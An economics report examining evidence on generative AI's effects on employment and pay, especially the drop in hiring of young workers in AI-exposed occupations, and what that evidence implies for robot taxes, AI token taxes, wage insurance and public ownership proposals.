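The size of the cost saving largely determines whether average wages rise. The forecasts' 27 percent saving comes from experiments with early generative AI. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model of past automation, a larger saving greatly reduced the real wage loss of men without high-school diplomas. Cheaper and more capable AI could therefore raise average wages by more than these forecasts imply. But the three wage models assume competitive pay, so they leave out worker rents. If AI replaces well-paid jobs as earlier machines did, lost rents would reduce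 the gain.

None of the three wage models includes new tasks. According to Economic Policy's summary, better outcomes for wages and inequality depend on new tasks for workers, especially those with middle and low pay. New tasks raised wages in the past, but they probably also widened the gap between graduates and other workers, and those that AI creates could do the same.

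## AI's measured effect on jobs and pay so far

Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, economists have used payroll records and government registers to look for AI's effect on the demand for workers. They have found little effect on total employment or average pay, but a marked fall in the number of young people working in occupations with high AI exposure scores. It is much less clear that AI caused the fall, because higher interest rates, remote work and the end of a hiring boom affected many of the same occupations.

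### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed American evidence comes from ADP, a payroll company. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed a fixed set of ADP's client firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by the 2023 exposure scores. Total employment at these firms grew about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4 percent even in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

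Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and rose about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

The 19 percent estimate is based on the assumption that less exposed occupations would have grown just as fast without AI. But some young people who could not find an exposed job probably took a less exposed one, as displaced machinists become drivers in the task model. For every 100 young workers in November 2022, about 57 were in exposed occupations and 43 in others. By June 2026 the numbers were about 51 and 47. If the other occupations would have grown by 10 percent anyway, the exposed ones have about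 12 fewer workers than they would have had without AI, which is the 19 percent gap. If all of that growth came from people who would otherwise have had exposed jobs, the shortfall is about 6 workers, or 11 percent.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer young people. Young workers also left their jobs less often, and this decline was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. Layoffs may still matter in some places, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a California study of unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with college degrees.

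They also used Anthropic's data on conversations with its Claude models, which separate uses in which AI does a task from uses in which it helps a person do it. In occupations where the first kind of use was one standard deviation higher, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew about 10 points less. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 40. The second kind of use was not linked to lower employment, and was linked to slight gains for workers over 40. Higher interest rates would not obviously produce this pattern. However, Claude itself classified the conversations, and the data cover only one company's models.

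### What else changed after 2021

Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and test several other explanations. The table shows how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI relative to the least exposed fifth, at firms whose records go back to 2018.

| Trait of occupations held constant | Gap, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
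| None | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Suitability for working from home | −17.3 points |
| Share of job ads offering remote work | −15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | −9.1 points (could be zero) |
| Interest rates, remote job ads and degrees together | −8.0 points (could be zero) |

Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. The job openings rate peaked that month at 7.5 percent and fell to 4 percent by December 2025, according to a chart in *White-collar opportunities drive job openings* (Irwin 2026). Employers were therefore already cutting back before generative AI arrived. But the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, mostly have low AI exposure, so allowing for that sensitivity barely changes the gap between more and less exposed occupations. The sensitivity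 measure comes from rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that produce goods, so it may miss how expensive credit affected software companies.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This argument is weaker than it seems, because a single lasting drop in hiring would also widen the gap for years. Suppose people join the group at 22 and leave at 26. If hiring falls 20 percent at once and stays there, the group is 5 percent smaller after one year, 10 percent after two and 20 percent after four.

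The end of the pandemic hiring boom raises a similar problem. Young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations, relative to the least exposed fifth, rose about 13 points between 2018–2019 and mid-2020. It has since fallen about 30 points, leaving it about 17 below its starting level. The boom was over by November 2022, and a simple reversal should have stopped at the starting level. Relative employment could have fallen further if firms had hired too many people and then, because few of them quit, needed hardly any new staff. Young people would suffer most from this because they depend most on new hiring. However, the gap also appears among 18-to-21-year-olds and in jobs that do not require a degree, which is evidence against this explanation.

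Economists disagree about how much remote work, which may make employers less willing to train beginners, explains the link between AI exposure and weaker junior hiring. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job ads, found that the link weakens considerably after controlling for remote work. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to the ADP records, AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young people among new hires. The studies define junior workers differently, one by the seniority of the job and the other by age. Firms that went remote also seem to have been more likely to adopt AI afterward, so the two effects overlap, and the share attributed to each depends on which is counted first.

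The ADP study does not measure offshoring directly. Its evidence against offshoring is that exposed occupations also grew more slowly among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. But that group includes bookkeeping clerks, whose work companies can send abroad, so the check does little to rule offshoring out.

There is better evidence on whether a tax change explains the gap. From 2022, US companies could no longer deduct the full cost of software development in the year they paid it, which made developers more expensive to employ. But leaving out computer occupations hardly changes the gap, and leaving out technology firms shrinks it only slightly.

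Education is the hardest of these factors to separate from AI. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap. If the pandemic damaged recent graduates' skills, or demand for graduates weakened for other reasons, the smaller gap is closer to AI's effect. But if AI is best at what people learn in formal education, controlling for education removes part of that effect. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has a workforce that is more than 35 percent graduates, so the data contain few comparisons that could show which explanation is right.

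### National surveys

The gap seems to be this large only among ADP's clients, which are larger than the average firm and employ more people in exposed occupations. The table compares the ADP records with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey, for young workers between 2022 and 2024.

| Gap between most and least exposed fifths | ADP | Government survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 points | −2.2 points (could be zero) |
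| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 points | −21.3 points |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 points | +24.5 points |

The sources show similar results for office industries but different results for schools, hospitals and government. Part of the difference may come from the Census Bureau's revision of its population estimates in 2024, which makes measured changes in the number of workers unreliable. Some young people may also have found work at small or new firms outside the ADP sample.

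Government payroll data give some support to the ADP findings. The *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), a research note from Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, reports Tucker's (2026) finding that early-career hiring fell in exposed industries immediately after ChatGPT's release. In the adjusted data, however, some of these trends may have begun before the release.

### Missing jobs compared with a trend

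Comparing employment with its past trend requires neither exposure scores nor a control group. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labor-market research organization, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its 2005–2019 trend implies, about 31.9 million instead of 33.4 million (Irwin and Brown 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

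The 1.5 million estimate depends heavily on the assumed trend. If the assumed growth in white-collar employment after 2019 were a quarter of a percentage point a year lower, the shortfall would be about 0.9 million. The estimate also includes the effects of everything that has happened since 2019, and the researchers say interest rates and the reversal of pandemic hiring may have contributed.

Their figures on job ads are more informative about AI because they compare industries. In the year to June 2026, the share of ads for entry-level jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the broader economy. But in October 2026, finance and professional services led a rise in job openings, Irwin reports, although the hiring rate held steady.

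### Firms that use AI and firms that do not

A more direct test compares firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, covering 11 AI-exposed occupations, including accounting, customer support and software development. Statistics Denmark linked the workers' answers to monthly records of their pay, hours and occupation.

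Danish workers who used chatbots earned more than similar workers who did not, by about 9 percent if their employer encouraged it and 4 percent if not, but they had already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Comparing changes since November 2022, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours, even among people who said that AI saved them over an hour a day. Their estimates rule out an average effect above 2 percent in either direction. Users did change occupation more often, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed Danes, but too few switched to raise the average.

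Young workers' employment in occupations exposed to AI also fell in Denmark, so the American tax change is unlikely to be the main cause of the decline. But workplaces that encouraged AI use did not cut back on young workers more than other workplaces did. This is the strongest evidence against AI as the cause, though it has three limits.

- Few workplaces are untouched. Only about 6 percent of employers prohibited chatbots, and 41 percent of workers had used one at work even where the employer did nothing to promote it. The comparison is between more and less AI, though the difference is substantial. Daily use was 7 percent in workplaces that did nothing and 28 percent in those that offered encouragement, training and a company chatbot.
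- Firms may hire less because they expect AI to take over work later, whether or not they use it yet.
- AI can reduce jobs at firms that do not use it, for instance when a customer writes advertising copy with a chatbot and stops paying an agency.

The last two effects belong to the missing intercept. Humlum and Vestergaard use a model to argue that they must be small, because firms that adopt AI affect other firms only when their own employment or pay changes. That argument works better for competition between firms than for expectations, which can change hiring across the economy at once.

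Semafor reports that a study by Ramp, which sells corporate payment cards, found that American firms using AI expanded their workforce by 10.2 percent in the two years after adoption, and their entry-level staff by more. As with robots, growing firms may be more likely to adopt AI, and adopters may take business from competitors.

The technology also changed during these studies. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI's score on a test of software engineering rose from 4.4 to 71.7 percent between 2023 and 2024. The Danish records end in December 2024, so they cover chatbots but almost none of the later systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Studies that use exposure scores from 2023 will also measure too small a gap if newer AI affects occupations that scored low then, because the comparison group will include affected workers.

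### How average pay can rise when hiring stops

Average pay is a poor measure of AI's effect on wages when AI mainly affects people who never get hired. Suppose an occupation has 20 beginners who earn $25 an hour and 80 experienced workers who earn $40, and employers stop hiring. Over several years, the beginners gain experience and replace 20 people who retire, while AI lowers experienced workers' pay to $39. Average pay in the occupation rises from $37 to $39, even though the young people who would have been hired work elsewhere for $18.

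| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 20 at $25 | none |
| Experienced workers | 80 at $40 | 80 at $39 |
| Average pay in the occupation | $37.00 | $39.00 |
| Average pay including the 20 young people working elsewhere | $37.00 | $34.80 |

Average pay in the occupation rises 5 percent, although AI has lowered the pay of experienced workers and shut beginners out. A regression of occupations' wages on AI exposure would show this as a gain. If most people in the occupation are graduates, the increase would also raise the measured college premium.

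Following individuals over time corrects part of this error. Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2023) did this in *Technology and Labor Displacement*, using American earnings records from 1978 to 2016. When new labor-saving technology reached an occupation, average pay there fell modestly, but the earnings of people who had worked in it fell significantly more. Their method still leaves out people who never entered the occupation, and they are the ones the fall in hiring now affects.

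Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations, and checked whether changes in the mix of workers were hiding a difference. Among people who stayed with the same employer, real base pay grew somewhat more slowly in exposed jobs. Among young people starting new jobs, pay had no clear relationship with exposure. The differences were small compared with the gap in employment. Azar and his co-authors, however, estimated a wage penalty in exposed occupations. Base pay leaves out bonuses, commissions and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, so employers may have cut pay in ways that the ADP records do not capture. Wages also adjust slowly, so a few years may be too short to see the full effect.

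### Data that would settle the attribution

Brynjolfsson and colleagues say the ideal data set would cover every job in the country at frequent intervals, with each worker's age and occupation. Researchers could then see whether the young people missing from ADP's firms are working elsewhere. By linking the data to school and college records, they could also include those who found no job and compare the earnings of whole graduating classes.

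Economists would also need to know which firms used AI, when they started and for which tasks. ADP removes its clients' names, so researchers cannot match its records to data on adoption. The closest available comparison is between states. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19 percent in the states that use Claude most, and the decline was smallest in the states that use it least. States with heavy use also differ in other ways, such as how many technology companies they have.

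Even complete records of AI adoption would not explain why some firms adopted earlier than others. The best evidence would come from firms that got access at different times for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans. Researchers have already given randomly chosen workers access to Microsoft's Copilot assistant. If they offered AI tools to randomly chosen firms and compared their hiring with that of other firms for several years, interest rates, taxes and remote work would affect both groups alike. The experiment would have to record which version of the tools each firm had. It would still miss any effect shared by both groups, such as a general reluctance to hire beginners whose work AI might soon do.

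## What estimated causes can tell tax and transfer policy

A cause's share of the past rise in wage inequality is an average over decades. The 52 percent that Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute to automation, for example, covers all the effects of robots, machinery and software on the wages of different groups of workers between 1980 and 2016. A government considering a tax on robots needs to know how one more robot would change wages now, and whose wages would change.

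The average effect that robots have had on inequality can differ greatly from the effect of adding more. If a country's first 1,000 robots widened the gap between high and low wages by 10 points and the next 1,000 widened it by 2, robots account for 12 points of inequality, or an average of 6 per thousand robots. But a tax that keeps out the third thousand would probably prevent less than 2 points of further widening.

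Many policies don't require an estimate of why wages changed. An income tax depends on what people earn, whatever the reason. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, summarize the standard advice to redistribute more when wage inequality is greater and to weigh the gain against the work that higher taxes discourage. A cashier who lost pay to self-checkout machines and one who lost it because the minimum wage fell behind inflation have the same claim to help. The cause matters when a policy acts on it, for instance by making robots more expensive, or when a program pays only people harmed by one cause.

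### A tax on robots or imports

Economists usually advise against taxing the machines and materials that firms use. Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed in 1971 that a government that can tax every good and every kind of labor at its own rate should let firms produce as cheaply as possible and redistribute afterward. If robots lower welders' pay by $4 million and raise other people's incomes by $10 million, the government can tax the winners, repay the welders and have $6 million left over that would not exist if it had blocked the robots.

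Real governments can't tax each occupation separately, because an income tax treats a welder and a clerk with the same earnings alike. They can still redistribute from high earners to low earners, but high earners may then work less. Someone who makes $50 an hour can earn $40,000 in 800 hours, while someone who makes $20 needs 2,000. If a robot tax changed the two wages to $49 and $21, the hours would become 816 and 1,905. The high earner would then gain slightly less by cutting back to $40,000 to pay lower taxes, so the government could redistribute slightly more for the same loss of work.

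Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, turned this argument, which the economist Hisahiro Naito had made in 1999, into a formula. The best tax on robots is roughly the sum, over all wage levels, of

marginal income tax rate × (earnings / total spending on robots) × ε/(1 + ε) × (effect of 1 percent more robots on relative wages),

where ε is the percentage by which people work more when their pay rises 1 percent. No term in the formula is a share of past inequality, and only relative wages count. A robot that lowered every wage by 1 percent would call for no tax at all. The missing intercept in regional studies is therefore less of a problem here than elsewhere, as long as the effects common to all regions change high and low wages in the same proportion.

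Costinot and Werning applied the formula to estimates of how robots and Chinese imports changed wages at different points of the distribution in US commuting zones. The resulting tax rates are small. In their 2022 draft, the baseline tax is 4.28 percent for robots, with a range of 3.78 to 6.42 percent under other assumptions, and 0.07 percent for Chinese imports. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes 2022) gives ranges of 1 to 3.7 percent for robots and 0.03 to 0.11 percent for trade.

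The tax on Chinese imports is smaller than the tax on robots, even though the two had similar average effects on relative wages. American workers earn about 245 times what the country spends on robots but only 26 times what it spends on Chinese imports, so a dollar spent on these imports affects relative wages about a ninth as much as a dollar spent on robots. The baseline taxes differ by a factor of about 60, so the rest of the difference must come from where in the wage distribution robots and imports changed pay.

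In Costinot and Werning's illustrative model, cheaper robots raise inequality but lower the best tax on robots, because each additional robot changes relative wages less than the one before. Economists could therefore attribute more of the rise in inequality to robots ten years from now and still be right to recommend a lower tax.

In the same model, a government that can also set the income tax never wants a tax on machines above about 5.4 percent, even if it cares only about the poorest. If it can't change the income tax, the best policy ranges from an 11 percent subsidy for machines to a 126 percent tax on them, depending on how much it values equality. But the gains from taxing machines are then orders of magnitude smaller than those from reforming the income tax.

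A robot tax may also make sense only for a time. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022) built a model in which people choose their skills when young. In it, the government should tax robots while today's routine workers, who can no longer change occupations, are still in the labor force. Once they retire, the best tax is zero. The number and age of these workers therefore matter more for this policy than how much inequality past automation caused.

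### Lower taxes on labor and higher taxes on machines

A government can have a reason to discourage automation even if it doesn't care about inequality. Suppose an employer pays $30 an hour for a welder, who keeps $21 after tax and would not work for less. A robot can do the job for $29 an hour. The employer saves $1 an hour by using it, but if the welder stops working, the government loses $9 in tax. The country is $8 an hour worse off, because it spends $29 on a machine to do work the welder would do for $21.

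Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimate that the United States taxes labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent. Its effective tax on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after the 2017 tax reform. They estimate that the best rates are about 18 percent for labor and 27 percent for capital. Moving to these rates would raise employment by 4 percent, but the welfare gain would equal only a 0.38 percent rise in consumption.

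They estimate that if Congress left other taxes alone, the best additional tax on automation would be about 10 percent and would raise employment by 1.1 percent. The tax would apply only to machines in tasks where people have the advantage, since automating those tasks saves firms little. These estimates depend on current tax rates and on how strongly people and investors respond to them, not on the share of past inequality that automation caused.

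In this model, the case for an automation tax disappears once the government sets the taxes on labor and capital correctly. Lost rents make the case stronger, because firms target jobs that pay rents even when those taxes are ideal. For the welder who earns $30 an hour and could earn $24 elsewhere, a robot that costs more than $24 an hour is wasteful, and a 25 percent tax would stop the employer from buying it by raising its cost above $30. But the same tax would raise the cost of a $20 robot to $25 and stop an employer from replacing a worker who earns $24 and could earn $24 elsewhere, even though automating that job would have produced a real gain of $4 an hour. A uniform tax on robots would block both purchases, and tax officials do not observe the rents that distinguish them.

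In a published comment on Acemoglu and colleagues, Lawrence Katz doubts that officials could tell which investments replace workers, because the same kind of software may displace some people and help others, and companies would relabel their purchases to avoid an automation tax. He also cites French evidence that automation raised employment in industries facing foreign competition, and prefers wage subsidies and training for the workers most at risk.

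The most damaging objection to the estimated rates is in Eric Zwick's comment in the same volume. The model assumes that the supply of capital responds to taxes about as much as the supply of labor, with elasticities of 0.65 and 0.70. One well-known study of investment incentives implies an elasticity of 6 to 14 for capital. If investors respond that strongly, the best tax on capital is much lower than the estimate.

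*Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* argues that the answer depends on the benchmark. US law looks generous to capital compared with an income tax, but harsh compared with a consumption tax, which would not tax the return to saving. Building robots also takes the labor of engineers, whose pay is taxed. The think tank Tax Foundation adds, in *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers*, that the argument leaves out what cashiers can produce once self-checkout machines free them for other work, though it is disputed whether they find such work.

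### College, retraining and wage insurance

College expansion affects wages by increasing the supply of graduates, so its effect depends on how easily employers can now replace graduates with other workers. Suppose 40 percent of workers have degrees, and a reform permanently raises the graduation rate by 10 percentage points. Each year's entrants replace about a fortieth of the workforce, so after ten years 42.5 percent of workers have degrees, and the relative supply of graduates is about 10 log points higher. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.62, which fits the past century, the college premium falls by about 6 log points. With an elasticity of 6, which Bengali and colleagues estimated for recent decades, it falls by less than 2.

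Neither calculation requires knowing why demand grew. People who earn a degree because of the reform may gain a lot even if the premium hardly changes. However, forecasts disagree about whether AI will raise or lower the return to a degree. Existing graduates lose a little from the competition, and workers without degrees gain a little.

Programs for displaced workers help sooner, but some require an official to decide what caused each layoff. Trade Adjustment Assistance pays for training and extends unemployment benefits for workers who lose their jobs to imports. Robert Feenstra and Tracy Lewis set out conditions in 1994 under which payments to workers who change industries can be enough for everyone to gain from trade. But Trade Adjustment Assistance provided almost none of the extra transfers that went to places hit by Chinese imports. Builders and shop workers who lost customers when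 factories closed would have had trouble qualifying.

Trade Adjustment Assistance seems to help the workers it reaches. Some government investigators approve more applications than others, so approval is partly a matter of luck. Benjamin Hyman used this variation in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the next ten years than similar workers who were not approved, though the yearly gain had faded by the end of that period.

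Wage insurance pays displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. If the welder moves from a $30 job to a $24 job, insurance that covers half the loss pays $3 an hour. Insurance suits lost rents better than training does, because a welder who lost a rent has not lost a skill that a course could restore. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive (2024) compared people on either side of the age limit in the American program, which serves older workers displaced by trade. Eligible workers returned to work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the program appears to have paid for itself.

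Wage insurance doesn't help people who never got a first job, because they have no previous wage to insure. The clearest change so far in occupations exposed to AI is a fall in the hiring of young workers.

### Proposals for sharing the gains from AI

In 2026, members of Congress and AI executives proposed taxes, public shares and cash payments in response to AI. Only some of these proposals require anyone to show that AI caused a loss.

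A House bill by Greg Casar, Sara Jacobs and Valerie Foushee would tax large AI companies on either the value of the tokens they sell (the small units of text that models process) or their AI revenue, whichever raises more. The rates would start at 2 percent and 3 percent and rise when unemployment exceeds 5 percent, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would pay for jobs in construction, infrastructure and care.

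Tying the tax rate to unemployment removes the need to measure AI's effect, but the tax would rise in a recession that AI did not cause and stay low if AI reduced pay without raising unemployment. One provision does depend on the cause. According to a summary from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, a company running an open-weight model itself would owe the tax if it uses the model to cut workforce costs. Officials would have to establish that purpose company by company.

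Korinek and Lockwood would tax tokens only when consumers buy them, because a tax on tokens that businesses buy is a tax on production. Casar wants the tax partly to slow job losses, so it would act as a robot tax for software, and its best rate would depend on how additional AI affects relative wages. The evidence on pay so far is too weak to show the size of that effect, or even its direction. If AI narrows wage gaps, as Althoff and Reichardt predict, Costinot and Werning's formula gives a subsidy instead of a tax. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) finds that a tax becomes worthwhile when office workers and professionals start to consider moving to manual jobs, which economists could watch for.

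Taxing AI profits would not slow automation the way taxing automated tasks would. Suppose replacing a worker adds $10 to a company's profit. A 30 percent profit tax leaves $7, so the company still replaces the worker, but a $12 tax on each automated task would stop it. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) proves this for a model in which companies automate too much because each ignores the customers they all lose when workers lose pay. In that model, unconditional cash payments don't change the decision to automate either. They can still make people better off, and designing them doesn't require knowing what AI did to wages.

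Senator Bernie Sanders's bill would use a one-time tax to take half the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales and put it in a public fund. The Next Web (2026) reports Sanders's estimate that the fund would hold about $7 trillion and pay a 5 percent dividend, or roughly $1,000 a year per person. In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Sanders bases the public's claim on AI's use of humanity's collective knowledge, so his argument doesn't depend on AI eliminating jobs. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

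Korinek and Lockwood see a different advantage in public shares, which can act as insurance for a government that doesn't know how large AI's effect will be. If AI stalls, the shares earn little, but the public needs little compensation. If AI replaces much human work, the shares pay more just as revenue from wage taxes shrinks. But they think a surprise levy on existing wealth is impractical because of concerns such as the risk of frightening investors, who may expect another one.

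Hogg (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI firms to Fund Universal Income*, reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, supports a universal basic income if AI permanently reduces the demand for labor. Taxes on AI companies or capital gains would pay for it. Applying that condition would require distinguishing a permanent fall in demand from a recession or a hiring slump, which economists have not yet managed to do for young workers. Amodei also suggests wage insurance and tax incentives for companies that avoid layoffs, which could begin without that evidence.

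Two other bills in Congress would require better records of layoffs in which AI played a part. Those records would not include the young people whom employers never hired.

How a transfer is funded also affects inequality. Korinek and Lockwood favor consumption taxes as AI reduces labor's share of income, because these taxes reach the spending of wealthy people without discouraging saving. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) calculates that a basic income funded this way reduces inequality, but by less than one funded by taxes on capital and AI, whose ownership is more concentrated. In the model of *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), a tax on workers whom AI helps funds a transfer to protect the wages of workers it replaces. The tax rate needed first rises as AI improves, then falls as the gains grow large enough to pay for the transfer more easily.

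### If automation caused 20 percent of the rise

The table shows how the main recommendations would change if new evidence showed that automation caused 20 percent, rather than 50 percent, of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980.

| Policy | What its design depends on | Change if automation's share is 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive taxes and cash payments | The gap in incomes, and how much less people work when taxes rise | None |
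| Robot tax to reduce inequality | The effect of one more robot on relative wages | From 4.3 to 1.7 percent, or none |
| Lower taxes on labor, higher on capital | Current tax rates, and how workers and investors respond | None |
| Automation tax to protect worker rents | How far pay in the affected jobs exceeds the alternative | Lower only if rents are smaller |
| College expansion | How easily employers replace graduates with others | Little |
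| Wage insurance for all displaced workers | The size of their losses | None |
| Public shares in AI companies | The public's claim on future profits | None |

The robot tax has two entries because the lower share could arise in two ways. Automation's contribution is the amount of automation times the effect of each unit. If each robot widened wage gaps only two fifths as much as economists had thought, the best tax would fall in proportion, from 4.3 to 1.7 percent. If each robot had the effect they had thought but there had been less automation, the tax would stay at 4.3 percent, because the number of robots cancels out of the formula. A government cannot work out which of these is true from automation's share alone.

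The change would matter more for policies that try to steer invention. Korinek and Lockwood describe research by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on taxes that would lead companies to develop tools that help workers instead of replacing them. If replacing workers does less harm than economists had thought, redirecting research brings less benefit, but the taxes would cause as much distortion as before.

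The lower share would not by itself justify a higher minimum wage or stronger unions. Something else must have caused the other 30 points, but it could be trade, the supply of graduates or a force nobody has measured. Justifying a higher minimum wage would still require evidence of how an increase affects pay and jobs today.
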